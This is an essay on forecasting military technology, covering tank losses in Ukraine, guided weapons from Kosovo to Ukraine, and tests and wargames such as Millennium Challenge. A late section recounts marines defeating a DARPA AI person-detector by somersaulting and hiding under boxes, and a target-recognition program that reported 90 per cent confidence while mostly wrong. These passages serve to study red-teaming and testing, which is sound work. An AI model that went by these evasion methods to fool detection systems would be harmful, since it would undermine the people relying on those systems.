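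Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), a blog post that praises the book, points out that Biddle allowed for cases where numbers or technology overwhelm skill, and that he thought advanced American weapons would probably have won in 1991 anyway. These exceptions make the theory harder to refute, since a defender can treat any battle that doesn't fit as one of them. Still, the theory is easier to test than vaguer claims about skill or morale, because an observer can check for reserves, camouflage and infantry support before the battle begins.

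A more serious objection is that the modern system depends on hiding, which cheap drones over every field may in future make impossible. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, disagrees with Biddle. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), he credits Ukraine with changing the doctrine of modern war. The essay in War on the Rocks is closer to Biddle's view. It describes drones as a real innovation but questions whether they amount to a revolution, and it cites the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was really "the age of bad infantry".

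### Counting wrecks in Ukraine

Drones had already led some people to declare the tank obsolete in 2020, when Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military research centre, reports that Azerbaijan claimed to have knocked out more than 250 tanks and armoured vehicles by early October and posted many videos of the strikes on social media. The figure is Azerbaijan's own, and armies rarely publish footage of misses.

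In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, August 2023), Stephen Biddle used tank losses to argue that the war was less new than it looked. He wrote that Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, and that this was not unusual. By June 2025, Oryx, a group of volunteers who count vehicles in photographs and films, had counted 4,030 lost Russian tanks, against a pre-war operational fleet of 2,800 to 3,330 (Powers, *Historical Armor Losses*, 2025).

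| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those at the start |
|---|---|
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Russia, February 2022 to June 2025 | about 120–140% |

Over 39 months, Russia lost an average of about 40 per cent of its original tank fleet a year, roughly a third of the German rate in 1943 and 1944. But the figures are not strictly comparable. Many of the British tanks counted as lost at Amiens had only broken down. The wartime armies also received thousands of new tanks during the year, which are included in the losses but not in the starting number.

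Oryx can count only losses that someone has filmed. Ukraine's general staff reports much higher Russian losses, but Powers suspects that it counts some tanks twice, because Russian crews recover damaged tanks, repair them and lose them again. The causes of losses are also uncertain. *Pressure on the Tank?*, a newsletter article, traces the common claim that drones cause about 65 per cent of Russian tank losses to a NATO assessment and Ukrainian sources. That figure may include tanks that mines had already stopped.

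The largest gap is that a count of wrecks doesn't show how many tanks went into battle. The same newsletter reports that Russia lost about 26 vehicles a day in 2022 and fewer than eight a day by late 2025. It attributes the fall to Russian commanders having largely stopped using tanks, so the lower losses don't show that tanks had become safer. Suppose an army sends out 100 tanks a week and loses 20, and a few years later sends out ten a week and loses five. Its losses have fallen by three quarters, but the risk to each tank has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Nobody outside the two armies has the figures to make this calculation for Ukraine.

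Russia nevertheless took more ground in 2025 than in 2024, with soldiers who advanced on foot, on motorcycles and occasionally on horseback. Drones had reduced the use of tanks without stopping the attacks. Powers also describes Russian armour driving head-on in columns with little coordination, tactics that Biddle's theory predicts would fail against older weapons too.

### Cages, spikes and escorts

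Crews on both sides welded metal cages over their turrets to set off a drone's warhead before it touched the armour, and both armies jammed the radio links that guide drones. Isegoria's *This tactic pairs two tanks with continuous drone support* (2026) quotes Russia's defence ministry describing a tactic in which one tank fires from a distance while another rushes forward, and the two keep switching roles so that neither is a stationary target.

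These measures did not always work. *How Russian Drones Forced Ukraine To Park Its M1 Abrams Tanks* (Newdick, September 2026) reports that a Ukrainian regiment stopped sending out its American tanks after two operations with heavy losses near Pokrovsk. The regiment had not given up on tanks, but it wanted a way to counter drones before using them again.

About a month later, Axe's *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire* (2026) described what may be part of that answer. Ukraine sent out a tank covered in metal spikes with a Bradley, a lighter armoured vehicle, under an escort of friendly drones, and both vehicles came back. One successful trip is weak evidence, and journalists are more likely to report an unusual success than another burnt-out tank. But it fits the wider pattern in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (Institute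 for the Study of War, May 2026), which reported that Ukraine had regained an overall advantage in drones and was bringing back small armoured attacks, though neither side could yet manage large ones.

### Is the tank finished?

The two sides of the current dispute agree on more than their headlines suggest. Janovsky, who helps compile the Oryx count, thinks armies still need armoured vehicles because the alternative is to send infantry forward alone. He also thinks current tanks no longer look survivable and upgrades can help only so much. Their designers expected the enemy to be straight ahead, so they put the thickest armour at the front and almost none on the roof.

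Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, who commanded a British tank regiment, makes a similar case in an article that InternetUA's *Війна дронів* (2026) summarises. He accepts that massed formations of crewed armour are coming to an end, and he expects fewer tanks, which would act as command posts for robots and drones. The Hoover Institution essay adds that drones have proved less useful for taking and holding ground. It argues that armour could take and hold ground again if armies learn to win control of the air from enemy drones.

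Digby's cost comparison has become more lopsided, since an attack drone can cost a few hundred dollars and a modern tank several million. That doesn't by itself show that the tank is obsolete, because a commander who needs to cross a field under machine-gun fire has to compare the tank with other ways of crossing it. The predictions of the tank's end in 1970 and 1973 were wrong, but today's may still be right, since horse cavalry also adapted for decades before armies gave it up.

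The massed armoured breakthrough that Fuller hoped for and Germany achieved in 1940 has clearly ended for now. Small attacks are possible again where Ukraine controls the air just above the ground, but only as long as Russia does not regain the advantage in drones. A forecast that tanks will be effective again would therefore rest on the assumption that the enemy will not adapt, as does a forecast that they are obsolete.

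## Combat records: precision weapons since 1991

A soldier had to steer the anti-tank missiles of 1973 by hand all the way to the target. Later guided weapons need less human control. In 1991 an American-led coalition used them against the Iraqi army that had occupied Kuwait, then drove that army out in a ground war of 100 hours with very few losses of its own. Many American officers concluded that the United States would soon see almost everything on a battlefield, hit whatever it saw and win its wars quickly. Since then Yugoslavia, the Taliban, Iraqi insurgents, China and Russia have all found ways to counter precision weapons.

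### How a guided weapon finds its target

A precision weapon is a bomb, shell or missile with guidance that steers it to its target. With a laser-guided bomb, someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and the bomb steers towards it. The beam has to stay on the target until the bomb lands, so cloud, smoke or dust can spoil the attack.

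A satellite-guided bomb flies to a point on the map. The best-known American type, the JDAM, is a kit of fins and electronics that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. According to *Jamming JDAM*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, the crew loads the target's coordinates, and the bomb corrects its course using signals from at least four satellites. It can land within 5 metres of the target. If it loses the signal, it uses inertial guidance, which estimates position from the bomb's own movements, and should still land within 30 metres. The bomb works through cloud, but it misses targets that have moved, and a transmitter on the ground can drown out the satellite signal.

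Weapons with onboard sensors home in on the target itself by its heat, appearance or radar echo. They can follow a moving vehicle, but a decoy may fool the sensor or the pilot who chooses what it locks on to. An operator steers most small attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera, so an enemy who jams the radio link cuts off the operator's view.

However a weapon is guided, someone has to find the target first. Hiding is often the cheapest defense because it works against all of these weapons.

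### The forecasts of the 1990s

American officers expected a "revolution in military affairs", in which new technology, above all better sensors and computer networks, would change war so much that armies without it could not compete. Admiral William Owens, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, gave an influential version of this forecast. His paper *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996) argued that separate programmes were merging into one large system that would bring "a qualitative jump in our ability to use military force effectively". He had also written the introduction to Libicki and Johnson's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), whose title expresses the hope of knowing nearly everything about a battlefield.

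In October 1996, General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the twenty-first century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reports that the remark became an unofficial Air Force slogan.

Both men were mainly making performance forecasts. The effect forecast was that wars would be short and few Americans would die in them. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, wrote in a 1993 strategy paper, quoted in Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, that the country needed the technology to "win quickly and with minimum casualties". That was a goal, but the Gulf War had made it look attainable, partly because coalition casualties had been far lower than forecast.

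Some officers doubted all this at the time. An article from the Marine Corps Association objected to "extraordinary claims" that technology might remove the "fog" and "friction" of war, Clausewitz's words for uncertainty and for everything that goes wrong. Echevarria (1998), in *Tomorrow's Army*, compared the salesmen of his day, who promised units with three to five times the firepower, to the theorists before 1914. Those theorists understood how deadly modern guns were but assumed that an attacker with superior firepower could still cross open ground.

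People can now check Fogleman's forecast, because its deadline was the end of 2025. It covered only things that move, and an enemy can choose to stay still.

### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. NATO had prepared for a few days of attacks, but the campaign lasted 78 days. According to Human Rights Watch, guided weapons made up a higher share of the bombs than in any earlier major conflict.

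Phil Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 ground-attack aircraft and made 73 strikes. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) recalls hitting a moving vehicle only once, on 8 April, about two weeks into the war. After that, the Yugoslav forces moved at night, under cloud or in civilian cars, which NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack. They also put out more and more decoys. Haun writes that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days.

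Estimates of the damage differed enormously.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO's review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, from a draft by NATO's investigators, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. NATO counted vehicles it had hit, including damaged ones, while *Newsweek* counted only wrecks. *Newsweek*'s figure of 14 covers only tanks. According to Hansard (2000), investigators also found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, and adding them makes 26 in the first column.

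Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, explains how NATO reached its figure of 93 confirmed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Pilots had reported 181. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes on evidence such as cockpit video. They discounted 19 reports as duplicates and 9 as strikes on decoys, and could not confirm the other 60.

Decoys therefore account for only about 5 per cent of the reported strikes. The true share may be higher, because some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes could have hit decoys that nobody recognised. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes decoys such as a false bridge of plastic sheeting and dummy weapons made of logs.

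Most of the argument was about the 67 strikes without wrecks. Rebecca Grant, who had consulted for the US Air Force on the campaign, defended them in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), arguing that armies normally clear damaged vehicles off the battlefield and that the Yugoslav army had sent about a hundred transporters to collect its tanks. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research institute RAND, doubts that many wrecks were removed. The Yugoslavs had few such transporters during the bombing, and one team of investigators found no drag marks, although NATO's briefing had cited some. Yugoslavia's annual arms declaration showed only nine fewer tanks after the war, out of 1,025. That figure can't be entirely right, since NATO found 14 wrecked tanks, but the number destroyed was probably much closer to 26 than to 93.

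Adaptation was one of several reasons for the poor results. Only 21 of the 78 days had good weather. Pilots usually stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid missiles and guns, and had to identify a target positively before they attacked. NATO also aimed few guided weapons at the disputed targets. *Newsweek*, replying to its critics in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, put the number at 40 of 956 munitions. Kosovo therefore shows that a hidden army is hard to find, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a guided weapon attacks one.

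An army that scatters to hide is usually in a bad position to stop an invasion, but NATO had no invasion force ready. The Yugoslav army could therefore leave its tanks under cover and go from village to village with rifles, and the number of Yugoslav troops in Kosovo more than tripled during the bombing. Haun argues that this makes the number of tanks destroyed a poor measure of success or failure. A low count may mean that pilots missed, or that fear of air strikes kept the tanks out of use. He judges the attacks on troops a failure because they did not stop the expulsions.

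Yugoslavia did withdraw in June. Haun credits Russian diplomacy and the bombing of fixed economic targets in Serbia. Grant thinks the army's losses also helped.

### Afghanistan, 2001–02

In October 2001 the United States attacked the Taliban, who governed most of Afghanistan and were sheltering al-Qaeda. Small teams of American special forces joined the Taliban's Afghan enemies and directed guided bombs from the ground. The Taliban lost control of the country within about two months, and many people in Washington proposed using the same method in Iraq.

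Stephen Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, examined how the 2001 campaign against the Taliban had worked, using interviews with 46 soldiers, airmen and analysts. At first the Taliban were easy targets. They placed positions on the skyline and walked out to inspect bomb craters, and on 21 October American observers picked out targets 8 to 10 kilometres away. By 22 October, about two weeks after the bombing began, some Taliban crews had smeared their vehicles with mud. By 5 November defenders at Bai Beche, in the north, were using trenches with overhead cover. Enough of them survived more than two days of heavy bombing to drive back a cavalry charge by America's allies. A second charge succeeded partly because the horsemen mistook a warning for an order to attack and reached the trenches seconds after the bombs.

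Before Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American commanders used every available sensor to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre battlefield for al-Qaeda positions. They found fewer than half the positions that troops later ran into. At one command post, the garrison was still fighting among five craters left by satellite-guided bombs.

Some of this change happened because better-trained al-Qaeda troops replaced Afghan conscripts and volunteers who had gone home or changed sides. Biddle's comparison of units partly separates the effect of these new troops from the effect of learning. By 5 November, units in the north that had already been bombed were using camouflage and cover, while those near the town of Ac'capruk, which American aircraft had hardly bombed before 4 November, were not. Units in the south sent a column of vehicles up an open road as late as 18 November, and American aircraft destroyed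 much of it. The lesson spread slowly because the Taliban had poor communications.

These adaptations did not save the Taliban. The civil war had been a stalemate for years before the Americans arrived, and Biddle concludes that guided bombs made the difference, but only where the allied ground troops were about as skilled as their opponents. On 5 December near Kandahar, a group the Americans described as an "armed mob" failed repeatedly to take an al-Qaeda position despite air support. A better-trained Afghan force took it the next day.

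On this reasoning, Biddle warned in November 2002 that Iraq had no credible, trained opposition, so a campaign there like the one in Afghanistan would be risky without a large American ground force. The United States sent a large ground force in March 2003, so his forecast went untested.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq

American troops reached Baghdad about three weeks after the invasion of Iraq began in 2003, which seemed to confirm the forecast of short wars. Insurgents then avoided the kind of battle in which guided weapons were most useful. They buried explosives, often old artillery shells, beside the roads that American convoys had to use. These bombs caused more than half of the American deaths from enemy action in Iraq.

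American jammers blocked radio triggers, such as mobile phones, so bomb makers switched to wires, pressure plates and infrared beams. Armour and jammers made the average bomb less deadly, but insurgents could plant more of them. Between 2006 and 2011 the Pentagon's organisation for defeating the bombs received more than $18 billion.

The Americans also looked for the bombs from the air. Greenwood and Savage write in *Technology and the Nature of War* that radar on drones could detect "tiny disturbances in the soil" above buried explosives and wires. The radar worked, but it reported thousands of disturbances, more than the available troops and drones could check. A forecast based on what the radar could detect would have missed this limit. They describe a similar problem in Vietnam, where American sensors on infiltration routes often gave false alarms and the enemy learned to interfere with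 the sensors.

Like the irregular fighters Echevarria studied, the insurgents chose their weapons only partly in response to American technology. They had few alternatives once the Iraqi army had collapsed. The error about Iraq was also about the war's aims. Guided weapons could help to defeat an army quickly, but the Americans stayed until 2011 to secure a new government.

### Chinese missiles

China had more time and money to prepare its response. Lin describes how Chinese planners studied the American victories and invested in weapons meant to keep American forces, especially aircraft carriers, far from the Chinese coast. American analysts call this "anti-access/area denial".

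The best-known example is the DF-21D, a ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 kilometres that China designed to hit a carrier at sea. A carrier's fighters cannot normally fly that far and back without refuelling. In December 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, the American commander in the Pacific, said that the missile had reached an early operational stage. That was almost twenty years after the Gulf War, whereas the Taliban took two weeks to adapt by putting mud on their vehicles.

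Nobody has fired the missile at a warship in combat, so the claim that it makes carriers useless is also a forecast of its effect. To hit a carrier, China would have to find it, track it as it moves and guide the warhead to its new position. The US Navy can try to interrupt each step with jamming, decoys and interceptors, or it can keep its carriers farther away. Keeping them farther away would give China much of what it wants without firing the missile.

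### Satellite jamming in Ukraine

The Russian army that invaded Ukraine in February 2022 had far better jamming equipment than any earlier target of American guided weapons. Satellite navigation signals are very weak after travelling 20,200 kilometres to Earth. RUSI puts their strength at about −127 dBm, on a scale where each increase of 10 units means ten times the power. A Russian Zhitel jammer can transmit 10 kilowatts, or 70 dBm. Over 30 kilometres with a clear line of sight, its signal weakens by about 126 units and arrives at −56 dBm, more than ten million times as strong as the satellite signal.

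Military receivers have some protection. They accept only encrypted signals, and some may be able to ignore whatever comes from the jammer's direction. Russia can respond by placing several jammers around a target, or by recording the genuine signal and rebroadcasting it with false timing. But strong jamming also interferes with Russian radios and shows Ukrainian gunners where the jammer is.

Ukrainian assessments reported by the Sun Journal describe more than one full cycle of adaptation and counter-adaptation over the JDAM guided bomb. Ukraine surprised the Russians when it began using the bombs in February 2023, but within weeks some were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. In May the manufacturer supplied a more jam-resistant guidance system. Russia then increased its jamming, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July, though the rate was above 60 per cent for much of the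 year.

The Excalibur shell did worse. In a 2014 report, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, rated a version of the shell 97 per cent reliable and accurate to within 10 metres. In Ukraine, its hit rate fell below 10 per cent. The final rate is uncertain because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and many landed unobserved. Ukraine stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped supplying it.

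Crews also adapted in simpler ways. Jamming could push a rocket from HIMARS, an American launcher, 15 metres or more off course, enough to miss a floating bridge, so crews sent drones to destroy jammers before firing. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command also asked for unguided cluster rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and do not rely on satellite signals.

One American bomb, the GBU-39, still hit its target nearly 90 per cent of the time. But Ukraine had received it only in November 2023, so the assessments covered less than six months of use. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that were working then to become less effective within a year.

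### The drone contest

Small drones became the most common guided weapons of the war. Both armies jammed the drones' radio links, and drone makers responded by changing frequencies within weeks or a few months.

In 2024 Russia began using drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video and the steering commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Ukraine was producing its own in large numbers by 2025. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and the cable can snag or break. Defenders hang nets over roads, shoot at the drones with shotguns and try to find the crews.

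Interceptor drones developed more slowly. In 2024 Ukrainian crews began ramming Russian reconnaissance drones with small, cheap drones. By 2025 Ukraine was using faster interceptors against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia first fired in September 2022. These interceptors lowered the cost of defense relative to attack. If a Shahed costs $30,000 and the defender needs three $3,000 interceptors to bring it down, the defender spends 30 cents for each dollar Russia spends. With one $4 million missile, the defender would spend $133 per dollar. Russia has since used jet-powered versions that are harder to catch.

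| Weapon or defence | Reply | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| JDAM bombs, February 2023 | Russian jamming | Weeks |
| Russian jamming of JDAM | Improved guidance, May 2023 | Two to three months |
| Improved JDAM guidance | Stronger jamming by July 2023 | About two months |
| HIMARS rockets, June 2022 | Russian jamming | Up to a year |
| Russian fibre-optic drones, 2024 | Ukrainian versions in large numbers, 2025 | About a year |
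| Shahed drones, September 2022 | Interceptor drones in large numbers, 2025 | Nearly three years |

Ukraine still had defences during the long intervals. Guns, missiles and jamming stopped many Shaheds from the start, but interceptors made it affordable to defend against hundreds at a time. The quickest countermeasures used existing equipment, while the slower ones needed new designs and factories.

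A countermeasure can also lose its effect. RUSI's *Iskander* reports that after Russia had improved its Iskander ballistic missile, Ukraine intercepted only 20 of the 128 Iskanders and similar North Korean missiles that Russia launched between January and the summer of 2025. It intercepted 14 of 78 Iskanders between 1 and 24 October. Six of those 14 interceptions came on a single day, when Russia fired 11 missiles. Ukraine often stopped either every missile in an attack or none, so the average rate is a poor guide to the next attack.

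### Which forecasts held

People who think precision weapons transformed war have a strong case on accuracy. An American bomb of 1940 had a 1.2 per cent chance of hitting a 100-foot-square practice target. A JDAM that lands within 5 metres of its aiming point would almost always hit it. If jamming forces JDAMs to use inertial guidance, and half of them fall within 30 metres, about one in five would still hit, which is 17 times the 1940 rate. Some bombs in Ukraine missed by much more than 30 metres, but even needing several bombs to hit a target is a great improvement on 1940.

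The forecast of short wars with few losses was right about some campaigns but wrong about what followed. No NATO serviceman died in combat over Yugoslavia, and the Taliban and Iraqi governments fell within weeks or months. But the United States stayed in Afghanistan for twenty years and lost more than 6,000 troops there and in Iraq. The war in Ukraine, where both sides have guided weapons, has lasted almost five years.

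Fogleman's deadline has passed, and his forecast has partly come true in Ukraine, which he was not discussing. Drones monitor a strip many kilometres wide on both sides of the front, and a vehicle that moves there by day is in great danger. Soldiers survive by moving in twos and threes or staying in cellars, much as al-Qaeda's fighters survived by sheltering under rock. Cheap drones, many built from commercial parts, contributed more to this change than the expensive network Owens had in mind.

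Owens and Fogleman were forecasting American abilities. The spread of the technology upset their expectations more than either the mud in Afghanistan or the jammers in Ukraine did. A side could win quickly when it alone could find and hit whatever moved. Russia and Ukraine can both do this, so neither can easily gather enough troops in one place to break through.

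## Tests, exercises and wargames

Most forecasts of a weapon's performance have to be made before combat shows how it does against an enemy who has adapted, so forecasters rely on tests, exercises and wargames. The American planners of 1941, for example, started from bombing scores on practice ranges. A test produces a static forecast when nothing in it resists as an enemy would. The target may fly straight and level, or the defenders may have only current equipment. In a large exercise, the controllers may overrule an opposing commander whose moves upset the schedule.

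Suppose an interceptor hits 18 of 20 test targets, or 90 per cent, and none of the targets releases decoys. If the enemy then adds a decoy that draws off half the interceptors, the hit rate falls to 45 per cent. Another 200 tests against targets without decoys would have made the planners more certain of the 90 per cent figure without revealing the problem.

### British air exercises

In the early 1930s the RAF held exercises in which fighters tried to intercept bombers before they reached their targets. The bombers did well, which seemed to confirm Baldwin's warning that they would always get through. One reason, according to Holman's talk on Airminded, is that the Hawker Hart, a light bomber, was then the fastest aircraft in the RAF, so a fighter could find it and still fail to catch it.

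Both sides could manoeuvre in these exercises, but only with the aircraft and warning system of the day. By 1940 the defenders had radar and the Hurricane, a much faster fighter with eight machine guns, so the exercises were a better guide to 1932 than to 1940. Even for 1932 they probably overstated the bomber's chances, because nobody fires in an exercise and, as Biddle found, the rules favoured the attacking side.

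### Missiles over Vietnam

American fighters went to war over North Vietnam in 1965 with two main air-to-air missiles. The Sparrow homed in on radar waves the fighter bounced off the target, and the Sidewinder homed in on the heat of the target's engine. According to *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a study from the Washington think tank CSBA, tests before the war indicated that 71 per cent of Sparrows and 65 per cent of Sidewinders would succeed. Between 1965 and 1968, 8 per cent of Sparrows and 15 per cent of Sidewinders succeeded in combat.

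Engineers had designed both missiles to hit large bombers that flew high and did not manoeuvre, but North Vietnam sent up small fighters that flew low and turned sharply. The US Navy found that much of the decline had happened before the missiles met an enemy, so passive test targets do not fully explain it. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) examined each stage of a Sparrow shot, first with new missiles from the factory, then in the fleet's practice firings in the United States, and finally in combat.

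| Chance that each stage works | New from the factory | Fleet practice | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter's control system and missile guidance | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Rocket motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew shoots correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze sets off the warhead | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All stages | 57% | 23% | 13% |

A shot succeeds only if every stage works, so the bottom row is the product of the others. The success rate fell by a factor of 4.4 from the factory to combat. It had already fallen by a factor of about 2.5 in fleet practice, where nobody was trying to escape. The main cause was unreliable equipment. The newest control system ran for only five to ten hours between failures, and repeated flights under a fighter's wing or body wore the missiles out.

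The overall success rate fell by a further factor of about 1.8 between practice and combat. Most of this drop came from the crews, whose success rate fell from 96 to 68 per cent, a factor of 1.4. They often fired from positions where the missile could not reach a turning target, partly because the fighter's computer calculated ranges for a high-flying bomber. But the Navy also blamed poor training, since fighter squadrons spent much of their time bombing ground targets. Enemy manoeuvres therefore explain at most a factor of 1.8 in these figures, and probably less.

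Rules of engagement are harder to separate. Crews often had to see an aircraft before they could fire, because the equipment for identifying friends and enemies was unreliable. In *Promise and Reality*, a paper for the US Air Force's war college, Higby (2005) counts 321 radar-guided missiles fired between 1965 and 1968. Only 33 were fired at targets beyond visual range, and none hit, though about three would have at the overall success rate. On this small sample, the long-range shots that the rules restricted weren't working well. But the rules did push crews into close fights, where targets turned quickly and a Sparrow took about five seconds to launch.

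The Navy's table explains only part of the gap. It starts at 57 per cent, whereas the pre-war tests indicated 71, and its combat figure of 13 per cent covers a different set of firings from CSBA's 8 per cent. The full fall from 71 to 8 per cent is a factor of about nine, twice the factor the table explains.

The Gulf War of 1991 is a rough check on how much evasion matters. Higby reports that Iraqi pilots took no evasive action after American radars locked on to them. American Sparrows scored 24 kills in 88 shots, or 27 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the first years over Vietnam. The lack of evasion explains only some of the gain, because the missile had improved by then and radar aircraft gave the pilots much better information about where other aircraft were. Even against pilots who did not evade, the rate was far below the 71 per cent of the old tests. The 27 per cent slightly understates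 the missile's performance, because crews sometimes fired several at one aircraft, and once needed five to bring down a single MiG.

A hit rate also leaves out what the enemy does to avoid the weapon. CSBA found that the threat of long-range shots changed how North Vietnamese pilots flew and made them less effective, although Americans scored only two confirmed kills beyond visual range in the war.

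### Millennium Challenge

In July and August 2002 the American armed forces held Millennium Challenge, an exercise with more than 13,500 troops at 25 locations and many more simulated units, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. It cost $250 million. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a plan for winning quickly with better information and precise attacks. The scenario was set in 2007. The American side was Blue, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the forces of a hostile Gulf state. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts that General William Kernan, the head of the command, had promised free play, meaning Red could choose its own moves and might win.

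Van Riper attacked before Blue did. Red launched missiles from commercial ships and used other unconventional means, defeating the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024). The controllers then restored most of the fleet and continued the exercise.

Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024, describes how the controllers reduced Blue's losses. A retired naval officer calculated from the simulation that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships, which carry landing forces. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that this left Blue the ships it needed to continue.

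He also reported a fault that had helped his own side. The simulation did not allow Blue's defensive missiles to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer recalculated without any hits from the air-launched missiles, and Blue lost only one ship fewer.

The controllers had limited Red in other ways from the start. They moved Blue's ships into the Gulf before play began and refused Red's requests to lay mines or attack the ships on the way. Moving the ships may also have helped Red by putting them within reach of its missiles. Red could not begin a major attack between nine at night and nine in the morning. Red also had to show that its equipment could plausibly exist in 2007, while Blue fired dozens more of one type of interceptor than the navy expected to own by then.

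On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. One message told air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If that did not clear a path for Blue, the controllers would switch the remaining units off. From then on, Van Riper wrote, Blue was "no longer facing a thinking and adaptive enemy commander".

Neither side denies that the controllers restricted Red. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that limits on free play ensured a Blue victory. The two sides disagree about whether this ruined the exercise. Van Riper called it rigged. Kernan replied at a September briefing, quoted in *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), that it was "first and foremost" an experiment. He also had a practical reason to keep going.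 Real paratroopers and marines had only 36 hours for their landings and could not practise them if Red had already won.

Restarting after an early defeat is reasonable in training, but it's much harder to defend treating the rest of the exercise as evidence that the plan would work against a real enemy. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) use Millennium Challenge to teach students how not to run a game, though Anderson had served on the red team, so he was not neutral. Van Riper was also defending his own performance, but he did not object to every restriction equally. For example, he thought the biased simulated news service would have little influence on the assessment.

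The exercise only partly foreshadowed the problems the United States met in Iraq from 2003, although the National Security Archive's account quotes a claim that it did foreshadow them. Red showed that a weaker opponent might find a cheap way to respond. But Iraq did not sink an American fleet, and Red had not identified the insurgents' most damaging response, which was roadside bombs.

### Marines against a detector

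AI systems learn from examples, so developers can build in the assumption of a passive opponent before any test begins. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed to detect approaching people. Engineers trained it for several days on marines walking around normally, then asked eight marines to reach it undetected.

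All eight marines evaded the system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept forward under a cardboard box, and one covered himself with branches from a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed any of them. The marines had no technical knowledge of the system, but they guessed correctly that it would miss behaviour unlike the walking it was trained on.

The engineers could add somersaults and boxes to the training examples, but the marines could then try something else. A longer test would be needed to show how quickly each side would respond and whether the marines would eventually run out of ideas.

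Eight marines on one day are a small sample, but it is still informative that all eight got through. If each had had a 70 per cent chance, that would have happened only about 6 per cent of the time, so the true chance in that setting was probably higher. This calculation assumes that the marines acted independently, which isn't the case if they shared ideas.

### A failure without an opponent

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition programme whose software had learned to find a missile from one viewing angle. When testers gave it images from a new angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence.

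A change of sensor or flight path was enough to make the system fail. No enemy had hidden or disguised the missiles, so this was not a failure to foresee adaptation. Both systems failed on examples unlike their training data, but the remedies differ. Engineers can photograph missiles from more angles, and the possible angles will not change in response. But an enemy who learned of the weakness could exploit it, and a test that varied only the camera angle would not show how.

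The false confidence made the failure more dangerous. An operator who would have checked the image at 25 per cent might have ordered a strike when the screen showed 90 per cent.

### Letting the other side move

A tester can reduce these errors by giving someone the job of defeating the weapon. A red team is a group that plays the enemy or looks for ways to make a system fail. In a free-play wargame, each side chooses its own moves and the organisers do not decide the winner in advance. The marines were in effect a red team, and Millennium Challenge was a free-play game for its first few days, within limits. Some cyber tests of AI models still have no defenders who respond while the model attacks.

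Tests, exercises and wargames are most useful for checking a claim that a weapon cannot be countered, because a single success by a red team disproves it. A red team's failure does not prove the claim, since the team may have lacked time, skill or imagination, so it matters who takes part. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a review of American army research, criticised two of the army's programmes for studying future war because only army personnel could join, which kept out scientists from universities and industry.

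It also matters who picks the red team, because a programme manager has little reason to recruit one that might end the programme. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recommends independent reviews and investment in stages, so that officials can stop paying if a technology disappoints.

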